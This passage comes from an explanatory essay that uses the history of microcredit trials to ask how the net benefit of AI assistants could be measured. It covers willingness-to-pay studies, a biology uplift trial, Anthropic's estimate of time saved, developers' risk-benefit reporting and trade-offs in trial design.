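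Morduch points to one likely omission. Research based on the financial diaries of poor households suggests that many customers value microfinance more as a general source of ready money than as a way to finance a business. A family might earn $100 in each of nine months and $40 in each of the other three. It borrows $30 in each bad month and repays $99 over the good ones, including $9 of interest. This leaves it $89 to live on in each good month and $70 in each bad one. Its spending over the year falls by almost 1 percent, so a trial would show no gain or a slight loss, but the family no longer goes hungry in the three bad months. J-PAL reports that six of the seven trials found ways in which microcredit helped borrowers control their finances.

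Economists can put a price on such a preference by asking how much someone would have to be paid to give the thing up. Collis and Brynjolfsson applied this method to generative AI in a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article. They asked American adults to choose between keeping it for a month and taking money to go without it, and users wanted $98 on average. With 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion a year, nearly all of it not counted in GDP.

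Answers to such questions are more reliable when real money is at stake. In one common method, people state the least they would accept to give up a product, and a computer draws an offer at random. If the offer is higher than their figure, they get the money and must give up the product; otherwise they keep the product and get nothing. Exaggerating can't raise the payment and may make them miss a deal they would have liked. METR saw a similar choice, also with money at stake, when programmers turned down paid work because they would have had to do half of it without AI.

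Real stakes show that a preference is sincere, but people may still be wrong about what is good for them. The programmers in METR's earlier trial felt faster with AI but worked more slowly. The weaker shopkeepers in Kenya kept consulting an AI adviser while their profits fell, and the Turkish students didn't notice that they had learned less with the plain chatbot.

Habit can also sustain use. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues used the random-offer method to ask American Facebook users how much they would accept to leave the site for four weeks. The median answer was $100. The researchers then randomly chose which of the willing users would leave. Those who left reported slightly higher wellbeing than those who stayed, and several weeks after the experiment they were still using Facebook about 22 percent less. Part of what they had asked to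 be paid to give up was apparently a habit they were content to lose. The experiment excluded people who had asked for more than $102, and they may have had better reasons to stay. An assistant that does someone's paperwork may also differ from a social media feed.

Competition raises a harder problem, because the total can be misleading even when each person's answer is correct. In the earlier example of a town with ten tailors whose customers will not buy more clothes, each tailor earns $100 a week whether all of them have an assistant or none do. If one tailor gave hers up while the others kept theirs, she would lose customers to them and earn $80, so she would want at least $20 a week to give it up. The ten answers add up to a benefit of $200 a week, but the tailors as a group have gained nothing.

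Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found this pattern among American college students, who valued staying on TikTok and Instagram only because other students stayed. Students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while their friends stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

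AI assistants may not work the same way. A man who asks one to explain a medical letter benefits whether or not his neighbours use one, but a job applicant who uses one to polish a cover letter may only be keeping up with the other applicants. Surveys could separate the two cases by asking people how much money they would accept to give up their assistant if nobody else did, and how much if everyone they compete with gave it up too.

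About three-quarters of the households in Spandana's neighbourhoods had no microloan at the first survey, although a lender had opened nearby. If continued borrowing is evidence that loans are worth having, their not borrowing is evidence that most families thought they could do better without one.

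## How long and how widely does a result hold?

Seven trials could support a general verdict on microcredit in large part because lenders elsewhere offered much the same kind of loan that most families in Hyderabad turned down. Cai, Meki and colleagues compare the lenders, which were expanding between 2003 and 2009. All of them offered better terms on the next loan to people who repaid. Five lent to groups, and five steered borrowers towards running a business. The places varied far more than the loans did, from Mongolian villages to cities in India and the Philippines.

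A finding that holds in several different places is more likely to hold in a new one. After the seven trials, a lender offering the standard loan in an eighth country could expect people to borrow and invest more, and average incomes to change little. A single trial in Hyderabad, however large, could not have justified that expectation.

If the next place has a different mix of people, researchers can adjust for it:

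effect in the new place = sum, over each group of people, of (the group's share there × the effect on that group)

Suppose a loan raises monthly profit by $10 for households that already run a business and does nothing for the rest. The average gain is $3 in a town where 30 percent of households have a business, and $6 where 60 percent do. Predicting one town's average from another's in this way works only if the effect on each group is the same in both towns. In Meager's pooled analysis, that held for households without a business, but the effect on existing businesses varied so much between countries that knowing how many a new town has would not be enough to predict the effect there.

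### The verdict was on the standard loan

The trials tested the contract that lenders used in the 2000s. Borrowers began repaying within a week or two, before an investment could pay off, and owed the same instalment in good months and bad. Cai, Meki and colleagues suggest in the 2025 edition of their review that lenders may be "under-experimenting" with their products. Several later trials loosened the repayment rules. The figures come from that review, J-PAL and the Bangladesh trial described below.

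| Place | Change to the standard loan | Borrowers | Profit | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolkata, India | First payment after two months instead of two weeks | Women in poor neighbourhoods | 41% higher | 9% instead of 2% |
| Bangladesh | Option to postpone two monthly payments | Clients with good records | 25% higher | Slightly lower |
| Uttar Pradesh, India | Option of a three-month break | Mostly men, on their first individual loan | Higher | No change |
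| India | Repayment at any time | Street vendors | 15% higher | No change within four months |
| Colombia | Option to postpone three monthly payments | First-time borrowers | No significant change | 3 to 4 points higher |

In Kolkata, the loans ran for 44 weeks with fortnightly payments. A woman who borrowed $220 on the usual schedule would have repaid about $40 in the first two months, before interest. With the grace period, she could put that money into the business as well. Nearly three years later, household income was about 20 percent higher among the women given the grace period. But 9 percent of these women still had not repaid 24 weeks after the loans were due, and a lender that expected such losses might reasonably refuse to offer the loan that was better for borrowers.

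Battaglia, Gulesci and Madestam (2023), in *Repayment Flexibility and Risk Taking*, found larger gains without that drawback. BRAC, one of the world's largest microlenders, identified clients with good credit histories in 50 of its Bangladeshi branches. The researchers randomly chose 25 of the branches, and BRAC offered these clients there two vouchers, each of which let them postpone one monthly payment on a 12-month loan. Over the next two years, they had 51 percent more business assets than their counterparts in the other branches, and their household income was 17 percent higher.

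About 40 percent of those who took the flexible loan never used a voucher, and only about 2 percent used one in the first two months. The vouchers therefore seem to have worked mainly as insurance. A woman who knows she can skip a payment in a bad month can risk buying equipment that would be hard to resell. But the gap between a client's best and worst months of sales doubled, and the least successful clients with vouchers earned less than the least successful without them. The gain in profit disappeared where floods were extreme.

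*Asset-based microfinance for microenterprises* (Bari, Malik and colleagues, 2023) tested a much larger sum in Pakistan. A lender offered clients who had repaid earlier loans a business asset worth up to $1,900, about four times its usual limit, to be paid for over 18 months with the asset as collateral. It offered the control group an ordinary loan free of interest. According to J-PAL, the new contract raised business assets by $401, or 40 percent, and household income by $31 a month, or 9 percent. The effects were about the same at every survey from three months to two years. The researchers note that "a household cannot buy or sell a rickshaw one wheel at a time", so small loans may not produce the same gains.

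The Bangladeshi and Pakistani trials compared a new loan with an old one, among clients with a record of repaying. The earlier trials mostly compared easier credit with scarcer credit, among people an expansion happened to reach. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the borrowers rather than the loan. The Colombian result supports this, since flexibility did not raise the profits of first-time borrowers. Battaglia and colleagues also found no significant average effect when BRAC offered the vouchers with larger, collateral-backed loans. The evidence for each new design comes from one or two places, so it shows that a better loan is possible for some people but doesn't yet support a general conclusion like the one about the standard loan.

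### Four new models in eight weeks

Researchers chose the neighbourhoods for the Spandana trial in 2005 and published the results in 2015. Lenders could still learn from them because they were still selling similar loans. AI companies replace their products much faster. CGD examined 741 registered AI research projects and found that they planned to run for 11.3 months on average, long enough for the leading companies to release more than three generations of models. Writing up and publishing the results adds more time.

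The available AI models changed during the biology trial with 153 novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes 39 laboratory sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The AI group began with models that included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. The organisers added GPT-5 on 7 August, with 12 sessions left, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, with five left. In his post for METR, Luca Righetti counts four frontier models launched during the trial.

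The comparison between the groups is still fair, because both were studied over the same eight weeks. But the trial estimates the effect of having whatever these three companies offered that summer, not the effect of any single model. Suppose the old models raise the success rate by 10 points and a new one, if people had it throughout, would raise it by 30. If the new model is available for 12 of 39 sessions, a simple weighted average gives a gain of about 16 points, which is neither the old models' effect nor the new one's.

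Even that average assumes that each session counts equally. In the laboratory, a novice had to keep cells alive before trying to make a virus in them, so someone still struggling with the cells in August could get little from a model that was better at the next step. Comparing the AI group's progress before and after 7 August wouldn't isolate GPT-5's effect either, because by then the novices had weeks of practice and were working on different tasks.

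Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group. The researchers had planned the trial around success rates of about 40 percent in the AI group and 19 percent in the internet group. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other measures suggest modest help. In the AI group, 69 percent grew cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. In a model that pools all the tasks, the AI group's success rate was an estimated 1.4 times the internet group's. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean the AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62.

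The result is good evidence that AI gave novices little help in completing laboratory work in mid-2025, but it doesn't extend to all of biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of tasks done on a computer, novices with AI beat novices without it on seven of eight benchmarks, and AI working alone often beat both groups. The result is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

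### Getting results that last

One remedy is to have everyone in the AI group use the same version of the model throughout the trial. The estimate then applies to a specific version, and another team can check it. But the company may have withdrawn that version by the time people read the result, and participants who can get a better model at home have a reason to break the trial's rules and use it.

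Researchers can also run trials more often. Righetti proposes one about every six months, to check the quicker benchmark tests that companies run on each new model. If decisions required constant evidence, a "continuous" trial could recruit new people as models came out. He thinks adding another model is straightforward because most of the biology trial's cost was fixed. But splitting 153 people into three groups instead of two leaves 51 in each, which raises the standard error of each comparison by about a fifth. A continuous trial would also need new control participants throughout, since novices recruited in 2027 may know more about AI than those recruited in 2025.

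The interval between trials matters most when a release can't be undone. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards after a worrying result, but it can't do so for a model that people have already downloaded.

Short trials suit some outcomes better than others. In Sierra Leone, an eight-week classroom trial of an AI learning tool covered more than 1,700 students and measured a gain of 0.26 standard deviations in mathematics. CGD cites it as an example of a fast trial that others could repeat. Eight weeks was too short for most of the biology novices, and a trial that short cannot show whether students who rely on an assistant for years end up knowing less.

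Companies that release software in stages can also use long-term holdbacks, keeping some randomly chosen users on the old version while everyone else moves on. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) recommends this, drawing on a roundtable of researchers from universities and from companies including Netflix, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap between the groups after a year measures the combined effect of all the changes, even if no single version lasted two months. A holdback works less well if the people in it can switch to a competitor's assistant.

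A company could instead test each release against the previous one and add up the gains, but the uncertainty would grow with each release added. If the gains from four upgrades are estimated independently, each with a standard error of 5 percentage points, their total has a standard error of 10.

Chou and colleagues also describe shadow evaluation, in which a company runs the new model and the old one on the same real requests but shows users only the old one's answers. This compares the answers quickly without exposing anyone to the new model's mistakes. It can't show what people would have done with the new answers, and how shopkeepers in Kenya used the answers they got seems to have separated those who gained from those who lost.

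Some findings stay useful after the tested model is replaced. The clearest example is the control group's performance. Before the biology trial, experts disagreed about how well novices could do with only the internet, and Righetti thinks that settling this baseline will make later trials easier to interpret. The reasons novices succeeded or failed also stay useful longer than the overall results. In the cloning task, models often gave novices wrong DNA sequences and reagents. A later model that gets these right should help more with cloning, and researchers can check its sequences in an afternoon without recruiting anyone. Both groups also rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This suggests that novices needed to see sterile technique done, which more accurate text may not provide.

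Even good records of why a tool works don't cover uses that nobody tested. Suppose programmers in a two-week trial spend 80 percent of their time fixing bugs, where an assistant saves 10 percent, and the rest writing tests, where it saves 30 percent. The average saving is 14 percent. If they later split their time equally between the two, the same results imply a saving of 20 percent. But if they start using the assistant to move old programs into a new language, we can't estimate the saving on that work by reweighting the trial results. Chou and colleagues make this point about AI products in general, and add that no amount of data from the original experiment would help.

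### Where microcredit stops being a guide

The most obvious difference between a loan and an assistant is that a loan must be repaid. A borrower has to earn more than she owes before she gains anything, and most of the designs that beat the standard loan did so by changing when or how she repaid. Someone who gets nothing from an assistant can cancel the subscription, so there is one less reason to expect a small average gain and one less way for a user to be ruined. The lack of repayment also removes a benefit, since weekly payments helped some families in Hyderabad save for a refrigerator.

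AI assistants also get better and cheaper, so their net benefit can change even if people keep using them the same way. A service that saves each user $5 worth of work a month is a net loss to them if it costs $10 a month, but a net gain if it costs $1. CGD warns that a trial's findings may lose their relevance within months of the release of a more capable or just cheaper model.

High adoption weakens a trial of AI assistants, whereas the problem in Hyderabad was that too few people wanted the loan. Suppose a university gives accounts to a randomly chosen half of its students when 85 percent of the other half already use an assistant. If use in the first half rises to 95 percent, the groups differ by 10 percentage points, little more than in Hyderabad, and the trial is about as weak. As in the microcredit trials, the result would also apply only to new users, not established ones.

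Researchers can keep people away from AI for a while. The biology researchers lent participants locked-down laptops and phones, and only 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported using AI tools. But those participants were paid, and they worked under these conditions for four hours a day over eight weeks. CGD expects many trials outside a laboratory to compare the AI that researchers hand out with the AI that the control group adopts on its own. An AI farming adviser built by economists may look useless only because farmers in the control group have a newer general-purpose assistant.

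If assistants change the price of translation or the demand for junior programmers everywhere, people without an assistant are affected too, so a trial may have no control group for the largest effects. Oliver Hanney makes this argument in *There is no randomising a technological revolution*, an essay about development economics. He wants economists to run trials of particular tools, such as those for teachers and nurses, but says governments also need answers that such trials can't provide. Examples are whether a poor country should borrow to build data centres, and what workers in Pakistan and the Philippines will do if rich countries stop buying their call-centre services.

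For these questions, Hanney wants macroeconomic models, scenario planning and economists who will publish ideas when they are 70 or 80 percent confident instead of waiting for 90 or 95. Otherwise, he argues, governments will get their advice from lenders, AI companies and consultants, who all have something to gain. He also makes a suggestion that needs little speculation, which is that researchers could compare AI adoption in rich countries with the work those countries outsource abroad and see which orders fall first.

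Economists have good reason to be cautious. Yunus's claim that 5 percent of Grameen's borrowers escaped poverty each year was a large extrapolation from one estimate that proved fragile. A model of a whole economy can also turn a small error into a national one. Suppose trials find that an assistant cuts the time for certain tasks by 30 percent, and those tasks make up 10 percent of all work. Output rises by about 3 percent if workers fill the freed hours with equally valuable work, but it may not rise at all if they don't. The trials supply only the 30 percent figure, but without them the modeller would have to guess that too.

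The CGD note, which Hanney co-wrote, therefore recommends that funders pair people who run trials with people who build the results into macroeconomic models. It also recommends economy-wide research on policies that may matter more if AI transforms economies, such as new ways of redistributing income. Microcredit offers a modest precedent for this kind of research. Cai, Meki and colleagues reviewed studies of its wider effects and report that the long-run gains are small on average, but that the great majority of people gain something.

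Forecasters have underestimated AI progress before, which is a reason not to assume that AI's average benefit will be modest because microcredit's was. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave AI about a 9 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Superforecasters, people picked for their record of accurate prediction, put the chance at about 2 percent. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

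An Olympiad score measures how capable a model is, but forecasts of how much AI would help its users have been too optimistic. Before the biology trial, experts and superforecasters predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would complete the core tasks. In fact, 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group did. The programmers in METR's first trial also expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down.

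Both records can be right, because much of the trouble in those trials arose in the interaction between the person and the model, when the person had to ask the right question and spot a wrong answer. An assistant that carries out a whole task and checks its own work requires less of its user. If the gains were lost in that interaction, trials from 2025 will understate what such an assistant can do for people, and we would need new trials to measure by how much.

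## What should a claim of net benefit contain?

A new trial of a current assistant would supply one number, the effect on the people who took part. Anyone who claims that deploying the assistant does more good than harm needs several more. They fit into one sum:

net benefit = users × (average effect on a user − cost per user) + non-users × average effect on a non-user − fixed costs

Both effects have to be differences from the same alternative, such as a town where nobody has the assistant.

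The numbers in this example are invented. A city pays for an AI business adviser for 1,000 of its 5,000 shopkeepers. Each user earns $60 a month more than if the city had done nothing, and the adviser costs $20 a month per user. The other 4,000 shopkeepers lose some customers to the users, and each earns $8 a month less. Running the scheme costs another $12,000 a month.

1,000 × ($60 − $20) + 4,000 × (−$8) − $12,000 = −$4,000

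A trial that compared users with other shopkeepers in the same city would find a gain of $68, because it would add the others' $8 loss to the users' $60 gain. After paying $20 per user, the city could announce a benefit of $48,000 a month, even though the scheme leaves its people $4,000 worse off.

Suppose the city knows its costs fairly closely but has only rough estimates of the two effects. The table changes one input at a time.

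| Input | Best estimate | Plausible range | Monthly total over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on a user | +$60 | +$50 to +$70 | −$14,000 to +$6,000 |
| Cost per user | $20 | $18 to $22 | −$6,000 to −$2,000 |
| Effect on a non-user | −$8 | −$16 to $0 | −$36,000 to +$28,000 |
| Fixed costs | $12,000 | $10,000 to $14,000 | −$6,000 to −$2,000 |

Whether the net benefit is positive or negative depends most on the effect on non-users. A one-dollar error in that effect changes the total by $4,000, while the same error in the effect on users changes it by $1,000. Even if the city measured the users' gain perfectly, it would still be unsure whether the scheme did good.

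The city also left out customers. If 50,000 of them each gained 10 cents a month from better service, the total would rise by $5,000 and turn positive. This omission could easily matter, because in Jiangxi, loans to shops hurt rival shops but helped shoppers.

The sum also counts a dollar lost by a poor stallholder as equal to a dollar gained by a rich one, so anyone who publishes the total should also publish each group's gains and losses beside it.

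### Eight items to check

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a one-sentence template for reporting a result. The researcher fills in the people and their task, the kind of AI access, the outcome, the estimated change with its confidence interval, the alternative it was compared with and the period, then adds that any wider claim needs more evidence. This covers the effect on users, but a claim about deployment should also report the spread of effects, the effects on non-users, the costs and the exact model.

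| Item | Evidence that would fill it | What one may claim without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative | A control group whose tools the researchers chose and checked | That people did well with the assistant, but not that they did better because of it |
| People | Who took part, who declined, and how both compare with the intended users | A result for the participants only |
| Outcome | A measure of income, learning or wellbeing, named in advance | A gain in a proxy, such as minutes saved |
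| Spread of effects | Results for groups named in advance, from a trial large enough to compare them | An average, with no promise to any particular user |
| Effects on non-users | A trial that randomizes whole markets or workplaces, or a good natural experiment | A gain to users, with the total unknown |
| Costs | Fees, training, time spent checking answers, and the cost of running the scheme | A gain before costs |
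| Uncertainty | A confidence interval for each effect and a range for each cost | A best guess |
| Model version and date | The exact model, its settings and the dates when people used it | That some assistant once had this effect |

A claim with gaps can still be worth making if its wording is narrow enough. The researchers in Kenya could say that over two months a GPT-4 adviser seemed to hurt weaker businesses, compared with a standard business guide, but not how it affected neighboring businesses. A gap is most serious when the missing item could reverse the conclusion. For example, a city that left non-users out of its calculation would report a gain of $28,000 instead of a loss of $4,000. Leaving out the model version is less serious, though it makes a result hard to apply.

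A complete claim for the invented adviser might read: "From January to June 2026, 1,000 shopkeepers who used version 3 of the adviser earned $50 to $70 a month more than they would have without it, and larger shops gained most. The other 4,000 lost up to $16 a month each. After costs, the best estimate is that the city loses $4,000 a month, but the true figure could be anything from a loss of $46,000 to a gain of $38,000." A council could use this claim to decide to study the other 4,000 shops before expanding the scheme.

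### Cash as the alternative

The city compared its adviser with doing nothing, though it could have spent the same $32,000 a month on something else. Giving the money to shopkeepers would have had a net benefit of roughly zero, because they would have gained about what taxpayers paid. That is better than the adviser's loss of $4,000.

*Cash versus Kind* (McIntosh and Zeitlin, 2023) compared a child nutrition programme with cash in 248 villages in Rwanda. The trial enrolled poor households that included a pregnant woman or a child under five. Some randomly chosen villages got the programme, which combined lessons on nutrition and hygiene with farming schools, seeds, small livestock and savings groups. In others, the nonprofit GiveDirectly sent money to people's phones, and a control group got neither until the study ended.

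Nobody knows a programme's exact cost per household until it is over, so the researchers randomly varied the cash payments around the expected cost. They then used that variation to estimate the effect of a cash payment that cost exactly as much as the programme. The programme's cost is given as $142 per household in the paper's introduction, and the matching payment as $124 in its abstract.

After 13 months, the programme had raised savings but had not improved household consumption, diets, wealth, child growth or anaemia. Cash of equal cost raised consumption by significantly more, and families used it to pay off debts and buy assets, but it did no more for the children than the programme had. A payment of more than $500 improved diets, reduced child deaths and raised measures of child growth by about 0.1 standard deviations.

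The trial did not include a version of the nutrition programme that cost as much as the large payment, so it can't show whether more lessons and livestock would have worked as well. Thirteen months may also be too short for advice on feeding babies to affect their height.

A second Rwandan trial shows more clearly how a programme's apparent success depends on what it is compared with. In *Benchmarking a Workforce Training Program Against Cash*, McIntosh and Zeitlin (2020) studied poor, underemployed young people. Compared with no programme, job training raised their productive hours, assets, savings and wellbeing. Cash of equal cost improved all of these and also their consumption, income and wealth. A donor who had seen only the first comparison would have called the training a success and perhaps paid for more of it. Devex's *New study shows benefits, limits of cash transfers* reports that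 combining cash and training achieved only the sum of their separate effects.

McIntosh and Zeitlin cite the economists Blattman and Niehaus, who want cash to serve as the "index funds" of aid, a standard return that costlier schemes should beat. An AI tool that comes with devices, training and support staff should face the same test, because a charity could give that money to the people it wants to help. The test is much easier for a cheap tool to pass. A chatbot that costs $1 a month only has to beat $12 a year in cash, which is too little to have an effect that a survey could detect. A free general-purpose assistant that people can already get is a harder alternative for such a tool to beat.

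### Anthropic's estimate of time saved

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) makes one of the most ambitious published claims about the benefit of an assistant. For each of 100,000 conversations from Claude's consumer chat service, Claude estimated how long a competent professional would have needed without AI and how long the user had spent with it. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes and cost $55 in professional labour without AI, and using Claude cut the time by about 80 percent.

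The researchers then scaled these savings up to the whole economy. They weighted each task by its share of US working time and wages, and assumed that every occupation would adopt current AI within ten years. They estimated that this would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, about doubling its recent rate.

A simplified calculation shows where such a figure comes from. Suppose AI makes a set of tasks five times as fast, an 80 percent time saving, and those tasks take up 11 percent of paid working time. The method multiplies 0.11 by the natural logarithm of 5, which gives a gain of about 18 percent, or 1.8 percentage points a year for ten years. This assumes that people still spend 11 percent of their time on these tasks and find a use for five times as much of the work. If they need only the same mix of work as before, they finish it in about 91 percent of the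 time, and output rises by about 10 percent instead.

Anthropic gave Claude differently worded instructions and found that its estimates were similar, with correlations of about 0.9. It also compared Claude's estimates with the recorded times for 1,000 real software jobs. The rank correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude came close to the developers even though it saw only a title and a description.

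But a correlation shows only whether Claude puts jobs in roughly the right order. If Claude had doubled every estimate of the time without AI, the correlations would be the same, but a true saving of 60 percent would look like 80 percent. Anthropic did find that Claude tended to overestimate how long the software jobs took. The software test also covered only the time without AI, so the time users spent with Claude remains unchecked.

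The table sets the estimate against the eight items.

| Item | What Anthropic supplied |
|---|---|
| Alternative | A competent professional doing the task without AI |
| People | Users of the chat service, with tasks they chose to bring to it |
| Outcome | Time saved, as Claude estimated it from the transcript |
| Spread of effects | Differences between tasks, from about 20 to 95 percent saved, but not between people |
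| Effects on non-users | None |
| Costs | No fees, and no full count of the time people spent checking and correcting the work later |
| Uncertainty | A candid list of limitations, but no margin of error for the 1.8 points |
| Model version and date | Models in use in autumn 2025, with no improvement for ten years |

The weakest part of a net benefit claim is its account of what people would have done without the assistant. Someone who asks Claude to explain a contract may never have planned to pay a lawyer, and would have searched the web or signed without reading it. That person may well have gained something, but not two hours of a lawyer's time. The choice of tasks also matters, because people bring an assistant the jobs they expect it to do well.

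Anthropic acknowledged most of this. It called the 1.8 points an exercise rather than a prediction, said its method might overstate current savings, and listed randomized trials that found smaller savings or none. It also said the figure might be too low, because models will improve and the calculation leaves out any effect of AI on scientific discovery.

In January 2026, Anthropic revised the calculation using a million conversations. When it allowed for tasks that Claude failed to complete, the estimated gain fell from 1.8 points to 1.2 for the chat service and to 1.0 for businesses that build Claude into their own software. The estimates fell further, to 0.8 and 0.6, when it also assumed that the tasks AI doesn't speed up hold back the rest of a job.

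The estimate also depends on which tasks are counted. According to a footnote, the researchers counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times, a cut-off they chose because it reproduced the earlier 1.8. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given about 5 points. The published calculations therefore range from 0.6 to 5 points a year, depending on reasonable-sounding choices, and that range doesn't account for possible errors in Claude's time estimates.

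The study is good evidence that people were bringing Claude substantial work by late 2025, and that the time saved probably varied a lot by type of task. Repeating it with newer models could also reveal trends. But it estimates only one part of net benefit, roughly how much time users saved before subtracting any losses, so it can't establish that Claude made people better off on balance.

### Benefits in developers' safety frameworks

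AI developers publish a good deal about the dangers of their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with policies for keeping the risks of their most advanced models acceptable. Such a policy sets limits on risk, and a developer can follow it without estimating any benefit.

Some developers do mention benefits. ConductAtlas' *Meta Frontier AI Framework* quotes a clause in which Meta says it considers the technology's benefits as well as evaluating catastrophic risk. Such a statement doesn't commit the company to measuring the benefits.

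Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further by requiring the company to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and why. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and each must contain this "risk-benefit determination". The requirement does not apply to system cards, the documents that accompany each new model. The change notes for later versions of the policy, up to May, list no change to this requirement (Anthropic, 2026).

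The benefits section of Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, contains a different kind of evidence from a trial. It covers the good that comes from Anthropic being a leading AI company, with headings about favouring especially beneficial uses of AI, making safety practices practical and informing the world about AI. These may be real benefits, but the section's case for them consists of arguments about strategy, and it is hard to see how anyone could quantify them.

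Outside reviewers have found weaknesses on the risk side too. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research, though this is not a finding that the risk is high. By August, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of a stronger internal system, "Model 2", because its most concrete tests no longer detected increases in ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company had no plans to release that model.

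Uncertainty about a rare disaster can determine whether a model's net benefit is positive. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 10 million people each gain $5 a month from a model after costs, or $600 million a year in total, and that the model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so the model does more harm than good. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $100 million a year and the model is worth having. No trial of users could show which chance is right, so better evidence on benefits would not decide this case.

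In its policy, Anthropic also considers the alternative to going ahead, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The company promises that when it relies on such an argument, it will compare its safeguards with its competitors' and set out the benefits of going ahead.

The argument is reasonable, but it applies to benefits as well as risks. If competitors would release a similar model anyway, most users would get most of the benefit without Anthropic's model. A fair comparison therefore sets the extra risk against the extra benefit, because counting the whole benefit but only the extra risk would make almost any release look good.

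### The 33 guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines* draws on medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering, and several of its 33 guidelines would help fill the gaps in claims about AI. Researchers should name possible harms in advance, such as lost skills and over-reliance, look for them in both groups, and report them all, whether or not they are statistically significant. They should also report costs alongside effects and disclose any support from the company whose product they are testing.

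The most contentious requirement is the strict significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people in each group. Only three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers had more than 1,000 participants in total, so nearly all uplift studies that make a new claim would have to meet the strict threshold.

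The case for a strict threshold is that most new tools may do little. Suppose researchers test 100 tools, of which 20 work, and each trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual threshold of 0.05. They will find about 16 of the 20, but about 4 of the 80 useless tools will also appear to have an effect, so about one in five positive results will be false. With a threshold of 0.005, fewer than one of the useless tools would appear to have an effect, on average. According to the guidelines, replications in the social and behavioural sciences also typically find effects less than half as large as the originals.

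But if the trials stay the same size, the chance of detecting a real effect falls from 80 percent to about 50, and researchers miss 10 of the 20 useful tools instead of 4. Keeping that chance at 80 percent takes about 1.7 times as many people. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. At 0.3, a trial needs roughly 590 people, more than five times as many as the median uplift study has. To detect a difference of that size in the effect between two halves of its sample, it needs about 2,400.

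A single significance threshold also suits some claims better than others. A company that wants to advertise a gain should have to meet a strict threshold. But if researchers apply the same threshold to harms, they will more often report a real harm as "no significant effect", and the tool will stay in use. The guidelines to report every harm and to describe evidence as "suggestive" or "strong", rather than as a pass or fail, reduce this danger. Researchers should then report a p-value of 0.03 for lost skills as a warning, even though it would not be strong enough evidence for an advertisement.

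The guidelines cover only randomized trials, and some of the best evidence on non-users comes from other kinds of research, such as the study of wages in India after lenders cut back. The team also admits that nobody has tested whether following the guidelines improves research, and doubts that a lighter version would work because each guideline depends on others. That doubt is too pessimistic, because a small charity that can't meet all 33 guidelines could still run a modest trial and limit its claim to what the trial shows, which would be more useful than no trial.

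### What waiting costs

Temina Madon leads the Agency Fund, which works with the CGD to help nonprofits use AI. In *Where AI Meets Development with Temina Madon and Han Sheng Chia*, she says that some organisations measure impact too early, before the product is stable and before they know whether anyone uses it. Chia, who directs the CGD's work on AI, shares this worry. Both want developers to check first that the tool behaves as intended and that people keep using it.

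Chia also described how his team took about six months to find, enrol and pay 5,000 households after a hurricane in 2017. During the pandemic, he worked with governments, including Togo's, that used machine learning to identify poor households and paid 200,000 households in weeks. This gain was clear without a trial because the alternative was well known and the new method was so much faster. Checking whether the money reached the poorest families would still require data on who was paid.

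Most assistants are not such clear cases, and the cost of testing them depends on how the test is run. In this last invented example, a government can offer a tool to 100,000 people. The tool has a 70 percent chance of gaining each person $5 a month and a 30 percent chance of costing each person $4 a month, an average gain of $2.30. If a trial finds harm, the government withdraws the tool. The table shows the expected total benefit both if the tool stays useful for three years and if a better one replaces it after 18 months.

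| Plan | Useful for 36 months | Useful for 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to everyone now, with no trial | $8.3 million | $4.1 million |
| Run a one-year trial first, then decide | $8.4 million | $2.1 million |
| Give it to a random half for a year, then decide | $9.8 million | $3.5 million |
| Give it to a random half for three months, then decide | $11.9 million | $5.6 million |

Critics of slow trials are right about the 18-month case. Making everyone wait a year for the results loses about half the benefit, and even the year-long staged release does worse than no trial. But a short staged release does best in both columns, because half the people get the tool at once and the government soon stops the release if the tool does harm. The example assumes that three months are enough to reveal the effect. That might be long enough to measure time spent on paperwork, but not the loss of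 skills that fade slowly.

It also assumes that the government can withdraw the tool, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model, and that the harm ends when the tool is withdrawn. But pupils who missed a year of learning can't easily make it up. Waiting for evidence is more valuable in such cases, even if most people would probably have gained from an early release.

Microcredit did not wait for trials, and the lack of them hurt borrowers in a different way. Lenders used much the same contract for some thirty years before anyone ran a randomized trial of the standard group loan. In the 1980s, a lender could already have tested an option to postpone payments, which later raised profits for reliable clients in Bangladesh.
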